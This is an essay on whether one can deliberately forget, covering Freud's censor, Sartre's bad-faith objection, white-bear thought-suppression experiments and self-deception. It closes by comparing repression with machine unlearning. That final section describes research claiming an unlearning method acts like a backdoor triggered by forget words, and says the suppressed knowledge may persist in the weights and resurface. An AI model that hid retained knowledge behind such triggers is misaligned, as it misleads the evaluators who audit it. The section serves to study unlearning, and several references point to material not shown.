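Evaluators can store the removed content separately from the changed model they test. When a person wants to forget something, though, the memory, the wish to be rid of it and whatever keeps it out of mind all belong to that person, who must also avoid noticing what is going on. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for over a century about whether this makes sense, mostly in response to Sigmund Freud.

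### Freud on repression and the censor

Erdelyi's *The unified theory of repression* (2006) quotes Freud's 1915 paper "Repression", which defines repression as rejecting something and keeping it out of consciousness. In "The Unconscious", from the same year, Freud added that not everything unconscious is repressed. LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'* (2010) explains that some ideas are only latent, and otherwise no different from conscious ones. A friend's birthday, for example, is latent for most of the year.

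Repression doesn't delete anything. Erdelyi describes an early patient of Freud's who had trouble breast-feeding her baby. Freud thought she both wanted and didn't want to feed the child, and shut out her reluctance because it would have been painful to notice. The reluctance survived as a "counter-will", and she was astonished that she couldn't feed the baby even though she was determined to.

In a 1906 lecture to law students, included in his *Collected Papers* (1924), Freud compared criminals with patients suffering from hysteria, a common diagnosis at the time for physical symptoms without a known physical cause. He said that both have a secret, but only the criminal knows what it is. He also described a test in which an examiner calls out a word and the subject replies with the first word that comes to mind. If the examiner picks words connected with a crime, someone who knows about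 it may hesitate, reply oddly, or give different replies when the list is repeated. Freud looked for similar signs in his patients, and counted a pause as one even when the patient could see no reason for it.

Something has to select which ideas to keep out of consciousness, and Freud compared it to a censor. *Blacked-out spaces* (Galison, 2012) traces the comparison to Freud's writing of 1895 and to an 1897 letter about foreign newspapers that reached Russian readers with whole sentences blacked out. Freud later used Viennese newspapers of the First World War as an example, and the Freud Museum London quotes his remark that their blank spaces probably marked the most interesting passages. Writers could get round the censors by describing a quarrel between Chinese officials when they meant officials at home, and Freud thought that repressed ideas returned in similar disguises. He also held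 that repression takes constant effort because the ideas exert a continual pressure to return.

### Sartre's objection

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre attacked this account in a chapter of *Being and Nothingness* (1943) on "bad faith", which is roughly self-deception. His argument has seven steps.

1. A liar knows the truth and hides it from someone who doesn't.
2. Someone who lies to himself would have to know the truth, as the liar, and not know it, as the victim.
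3. Freud seems to avoid this contradiction by dividing the mind, so that one part deceives another.
4. Patients resist when an analyst gets close to a repressed idea. The conscious self can't be responsible, because it doesn't know what the idea is and often wants the treatment to work. The idea itself can't be responsible either, because it is pushing to come out. That leaves the censor.
5. The censor lets hunger, thirst and acceptable desires through and blocks others, so it must know what it is blocking.
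6. All knowing includes awareness that one knows.
7. The censor must therefore be aware of the idea in order not to be aware of it, which is self-deception again.

Spade (1996), in *Jean-Paul Sartre's Being and Nothingness*, summarises the result by saying that Freud has only moved the problem. Sartre also thought that some cases didn't fit Freud's theory. He cited patients of the psychiatrist Wilhelm Stekel who dreaded sexual pleasure and did their household accounts in their heads to avoid noticing it. They had to recognise the pleasure to turn away from it, and Sartre saw no reason to call any of this unconscious.

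Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Spade notes that Sartre uses "censorship" more broadly than Freud, who mostly kept the word for dreams. Spade also translates passages in which Freud says that the ego, or a part of it, does the repressing. Sartre rules the ego out because he treats it as wholly conscious, but Freud came to think that much of it was unconscious. The difficulty remains, though, because an unconscious part of the ego would have to tell one desire from another just as a censor would.

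### Replies on Freud's behalf

Freud had already considered and rejected the idea of a second mind. In "The Unconscious", he objected that a consciousness unknown to its owner would hardly be an improvement on the idea of unconscious mental processes. The International Psychoanalytical Association's encyclopedic dictionary describes his developed view as one of "psychical acts" that differ in kind from rational adult thought.

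If so, step 6 is false, because a mental process can be at work without anyone being aware of it. Freud (1912), in *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis*, supports this with the example of a doctor who gives a hypnotised patient an order to carry out after waking. The patient carries it out without remembering it, so the order was active and unconscious at the same time. However, Sartre could reply that the patient isn't hiding the order from himself, since the case involves two people and the doctor knows about the order throughout.

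The psychologist Simon Boag accepts that a mind can't contain several knowers, but doubts that Freud's theory avoids them. Freud wanted a single consciousness that turns to different groups of ideas at different times, but his explanation also requires something to do the censoring. Boag adds that the only evidence for the censor is the censoring it is meant to explain. Saying that a censor blocked an idea therefore adds little to saying that the idea stayed out of mind.

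In *Irrationality and the Philosophy of Psychoanalysis* (1993), Sebastian Gardner defends a more modest kind of explanation by parts of the mind, one that rejects parts that act like little people with their own plans. On his reading, Freud's explanations don't need such parts, because wishes and fantasies can shape what someone thinks without one part of the person intending to deceive another. If Gardner is right, Sartre refuted a cruder theory than Freud's. But Gardner's account still doesn't explain how the mind shuts out one wish and lets a similar one through.

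Erdelyi removes part of the puzzle by denying that repression has to be unconscious. He argues that Freud used "repression" and "suppression" interchangeably, and that Freud's daughter Anna introduced the strict distinction in 1936. (In psychology, suppression usually means deliberately avoiding a thought, which differs from its meaning for models.) Someone could knowingly avoid a memory for years and only later find it hard to recall, much as a developer uses a forget set and afterwards destroys it. But Sartre's example was a patient who resists an idea while unable to say what it is, and who therefore seems to know and not know it at the same time.

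### Whether a lock could do the censor's work

Another reply is that a mechanism can respond selectively to something without knowing it. A lock opens for only one key, and nobody thinks the lock knows anything.

This counts against the claim that selection requires awareness, but not against the weaker claim that selection requires information about the target. A lock has no awareness, but it contains a description of its key, because the positions of its pins match the notches on the key. A locksmith can therefore take the lock apart and cut a key to fit it.

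A lock is also too simple a model of repression as Freud described it, because a lock responds to a key but not to a description of the key. Suppose a patient has repressed his hatred of a dead brother. He might fall silent when the analyst mentions the brother, a photograph or the street where they lived, and become more evasive as the questions get closer to the hatred. The mechanism would have to connect all of these with the hatred, whatever words the analyst used.

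A mechanism that responded to fear would come closer to repressing something without identifying it. In passages that Spade translates, Freud calls repression an effort to run away, and says that the ego treats a dangerous impulse like a danger from outside. Someone who pulls a hand back from a hot stove doesn't need to know what the stove is made of. Similarly, if frightening thoughts turn the patient's attention elsewhere, he could avoid the brother, the photograph and the street because each has come to frighten him. The mechanism would need only a boundary, like "anything above 6" in the list of numbers, and no information about the brother.

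But a mechanism that blocked every frightening thought would block too much, since many people can't stop thinking about what frightens them most. Fear alone therefore doesn't explain why someone represses one thing and broods on another. The reply weakens Sartre's case for self-deception inside the censor, but it doesn't explain how repression selects its targets.

### The white bear

Psychologists can test deliberate avoidance more easily than repression. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987) begins with a line from Sartre and a version of his problem. A plan to suppress a thought contains that thought, so anyone who carried out the plan completely would have to suppress the plan too.

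In their first experiment, 34 students at Trinity University in Texas spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder. After a practice session, the experimenters asked half of them to spend five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of or mentioned one. These students then spent five minutes trying to think of a white bear, again ringing the bell each time. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. The table shows the average number of times that students in each group rang the bell, mentioned the bear, or did both at once.

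| Group | While avoiding the thought | While trying to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided it first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Tried to have it first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Both groups thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to. When the students who had avoided it first then tried to think of it, they did so about a third more often than the students who began by trying to think of it, an effect called the "rebound". They rang the bell more often as those five minutes went on, while in every other period the ringing became less frequent. The difference was statistically significant, though each group had only 17 students.

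When students tried not to think about the bear, the thought usually returned after they had finished a sentence and fallen silent. Many had decided to think about something else, which worked while they were talking about it. In a second experiment, students given one particular thought as a distraction were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards.

Wegner later explained these results with a theory of two processes. According to Simply Psychology's *Ironic Process Theory*, one deliberately looks for other things to think about, while the other automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has come back. To check for white bears, the automatic process has to bring the idea of a white bear to mind. If the deliberate process weakens, this checking can produce the thought the person is trying to avoid.

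The 1987 experiment doesn't show that people normally have such a monitor. To ring the bell, the students had to watch for thoughts of white bears, so the task itself required monitoring. Wegner and colleagues describe a follow-up in which one group had no bell. There was again no correlation between how often students thought of the bear while trying not to and how often they did afterwards. But each group had only ten students, so this is weak evidence. In another follow-up, students who hadn't practised speaking their thoughts reported the bear less often while trying not to think of it, so the counts may partly reflect how willing people were to report it.

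The evidence for the rebound itself is stronger. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic effects of thought suppression*, report that earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, consistently found it. Suppression less reliably makes a thought more frequent while people are still trying to avoid it. In their own analysis, Wang and colleagues found that increase only when people were also doing a demanding second task. This fits Wegner's theory, since a second task should weaken the deliberate process more than the automatic one.

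However, a white bear is very different from a painful memory, and Wegner and colleagues note that psychoanalysts usually apply their theory to threatening thoughts. The students also knew exactly what they were avoiding, unlike Freud's patients.

### Suppressing learned word pairs

The psychologists Michael Anderson and Collin Green reported in 2001 that avoiding a memory can make it harder to recall. Their volunteers learned unrelated word pairs, such as "ordeal" and "roach". The experimenters then showed them the first word of some pairs and told them to keep the second word from coming to mind. They left out other pairs at this stage for comparison.

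In the final test, volunteers recalled fewer of the avoided words than of the comparison words, and the drop was larger for words they had avoided more often. Recall also dropped when the clue was new, such as "insect" and the letter R for "roach". This suggests the avoided word had become harder to recall in general, and that volunteers hadn't just learned to associate "ordeal" with something else.

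The contrast with the white bear may arise because the two tasks identify their targets differently. An instruction not to think of a white bear names the bear, whereas in the word-pair task the experimenter shows "ordeal", a cue for "roach", without naming "roach" itself. The volunteer doesn't have to keep a description of the target in mind or watch for it between trials, because the experimenter has mostly identified it already.

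Other psychologists have disputed both the result and its meaning. In 2006, John Bulevich and colleagues reported that they had found no reliable forgetting of this kind in three experiments. Later analyses that pooled many studies found a modest effect. John Kihlstrom objected that the original experiment had little to do with repression, because the words were neutral and the volunteers still remembered most of them.

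Erdelyi thinks such experiments are relevant because he separates the mechanism of repression from its use. If people can inhibit a memory, they might do so to protect themselves from distress or just to stop it interfering with a task. He also cites a 2004 brain study by Anderson and colleagues that linked this kind of forgetting to activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps control thought, and to reduced activity in the hippocampus, which helps form and retrieve memories. The study is reasonable support for the mechanism, but it doesn't establish that people use it on painful experiences without realising.

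### Intending to forget, and Eco on signs

Billig (1999), in *Remembering to forget*, asks how anyone could intentionally forget something, since concentrating on forgetting it means remembering it. He doesn't think an unconscious "I" solves the problem, because it makes repression mysterious and impossible to observe. In his own account, as Erdelyi summarises it, learning to talk includes learning to express some ideas and repress others, until both become automatic. For example, a child whose family changes the subject whenever someone mentions an uncle might learn to do the same without ever deciding to forget him.

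The Italian writer Umberto Eco raised a similar problem about signs in his 1988 essay "An *Ars Oblivionalis*? Forget It!". Ancient and medieval writers taught an art of memory, in which a speaker links each thing to remember with an image in an imagined building. Eco concluded that there couldn't be a corresponding art of forgetting. A sign brings its object to mind even when the object is absent, so nobody can use a sign to cancel what it stands for. A note that reads "forget the 9" reminds its reader of the 9. Eco allowed that people can confuse a memory by adding more signs, but this doesn't erase anything.

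Eco's argument is persuasive when the person who reads the sign is also the one who has to forget, but less so when they are different people. A man could ask a friend to burn the blue envelope on his desk without either of them knowing what the letter inside says, because the words "blue envelope" bring to mind the envelope but not its contents.

A person can try the same method on her own memory by resolving to forget whatever she wrote on page 12 of her diary and tearing out the page. This removes a reminder, but the memory may survive. To find out later whether she has forgotten it, she has to try to remember it.

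### Deceiving oneself

Self-deception complicates the problem of forgetting because it also involves a false belief. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes two paradoxes of self-deception. The "static" paradox is that self-deceivers seem to believe something and its opposite at once. The "dynamic" paradox is that a plan to deceive yourself should fail because you know about the plan.

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that someone can hold contradictory beliefs if the mind keeps them apart. In one of his examples, a man has failed his driving test twice and has good reason to expect that he'll fail again. The pain of believing this leads him to persuade himself that he'll pass. Davidson's divisions are boundaries between beliefs, so he doesn't need a censor with a mind of its own. But the boundary has to separate these two beliefs in particular, and Davidson says less about how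 it comes to be there.

Mele thinks most self-deception involves neither contradictory beliefs nor a plan. Suppose a journal rejects someone's article. He wants to believe the reviewers were wrong, so he looks hard for mistakes in their comments and makes little effort to find any in his article. He may end up confident that the article is good without ever having believed it was bad. His wish identifies the belief he would like to have, and he doesn't need to recognise the truth to avoid it. This resembles telling a developer only what a model should keep.

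Mele's account fits many everyday cases, but some behaviour is harder to explain without hidden knowledge. If a woman searches her whole house for a lost passport but always skips the one drawer that holds her husband's love letters to someone else, she has apparently registered which drawer to avoid.

### Knowing something without being able to say it

People who can't recall a fact can sometimes still tell that they know it, as when a name is on the tip of their tongue. In the 1960s, the psychologist Joseph Hart found that people who couldn't recall an answer could often predict whether they would recognise it among several options. The feeling of knowing a fact is therefore partly independent of the fact itself, as known-entity features are in language models, and it can be wrong.

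In other cases, people don't know that they have the knowledge. Galison gives an example from Freud's own life. At fourteen, Freud received the works of Ludwig Börne, the only books he kept from his childhood library. Decades later, he was astonished to find in them a passage he had apparently forgotten. It discussed censorship by governments and by public opinion, and it resembled his own idea of a censor in the mind. The resemblance suggests that Börne influenced him but doesn't prove it, because the idea was not hard to think of in a city with so much censorship.

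A sincere "I don't know" is weak evidence that a memory is gone. Erdelyi reports that people can recover some lost memories by continuing to try, and that other memories show up only in what people do. But he also discusses experiments that induced false memories, so an answer that emerges after many attempts may be an invention. CONFS builds a forget set from a model's answers, so it can also miss knowledge the model has and include answers the model invented.

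### Comparison with machine unlearning

Freud, Sartre, Wegner and Eco wrote about people, and the comparisons with unlearning are this section's own inferences. Dang and colleagues claim that RMU works like a backdoor, with forget words as triggers, but the comparison between such a trigger and Freud's censor is also this section's inference.

The table compares repression with retraining from scratch and with systems such as ECO, which keeps a classifier in front of the model.

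| | Repression, according to Freud | Retraining from scratch | A detector that stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies the target | Part of the same mind | A person or program outside the model | A classifier or trigger |
| How long it has to work | As long as the idea persists | Until training starts | As long as the system runs |
| Who has to be deceived | The person who represses | Nobody | Nobody |
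| Where the content is afterwards | In the same mind | Outside the model, if anywhere | Usually still in the weights |

Sartre's argument depends on the deceiver and the deceived being the same person. When a company retrains a model without a man's forum posts, other people identify the posts, and the new model does not need to represent them in order to exclude them. A person could forget in this way only if someone else, such as a surgeon, could find and remove a single memory and then destroy the notes.

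Wegner's monitor makes an unwanted thought more likely because it checks for the thought in the same mind that is trying to avoid it. ECO's classifier also checks every prompt for its target, but it runs outside the language model, so its checking doesn't make the model more likely to produce the unwanted text. An instruction to pretend never to have heard of Harry Potter is more like the white-bear task, because it puts the name into the model's input. Even so, a language model might not show a rebound. The students' rebound came after the experimenters had told them to stop avoiding the bear, and a model needn't carry anything over from one conversation to the next.

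The analogy with repression is closest when both the detector and the knowledge remain in the model. If RMU's trigger stops working, the model may start answering again, much as Freud expected a repressed idea to return once repression weakened. The traces of unlearning can also reveal its subject, like the blank spaces in a censored Viennese newspaper. Dang and colleagues put "SARS-CoV-2" into harmless questions, which resembles the test Freud described, where an examiner called out words connected with a crime and watched for a disturbance in the suspect's response.

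The unlearning experiments also suggest a weakness in the examiner's method. A model might break down at a forget word without retaining any knowledge of the subject. Similarly, a suspect might hesitate at the word "knife" because he fears an accusation rather than because he knows about the stabbing. His hesitation shows that he reacts to the word, but it doesn't show what he knows.

ECO's classifier also bears on Sartre's objection, which assumes that selectively blocking a subject requires knowing what is blocked, and that knowing requires awareness that one knows. The classifier can separate questions about law from questions about jurisprudence, which a lock couldn't do. If this counts as knowing the difference, then knowing doesn't require awareness that one knows, unless a small text classifier has such awareness. If it doesn't count as knowing, then something can block one subject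 and let a closely related one through without knowing what it blocks. Either way, the classifier seems to be a counterexample to one of Sartre's assumptions.

This doesn't establish that people repress memories in the way Freud thought. The classifier learned the boundary from examples that people had already sorted by subject. If a similar mechanism operates in the mind, it must have learned which wishes to block. It might have learned this from fear of a parent's disapproval, but the child would then have had to recognise at least some of those wishes before learning to avoid them.
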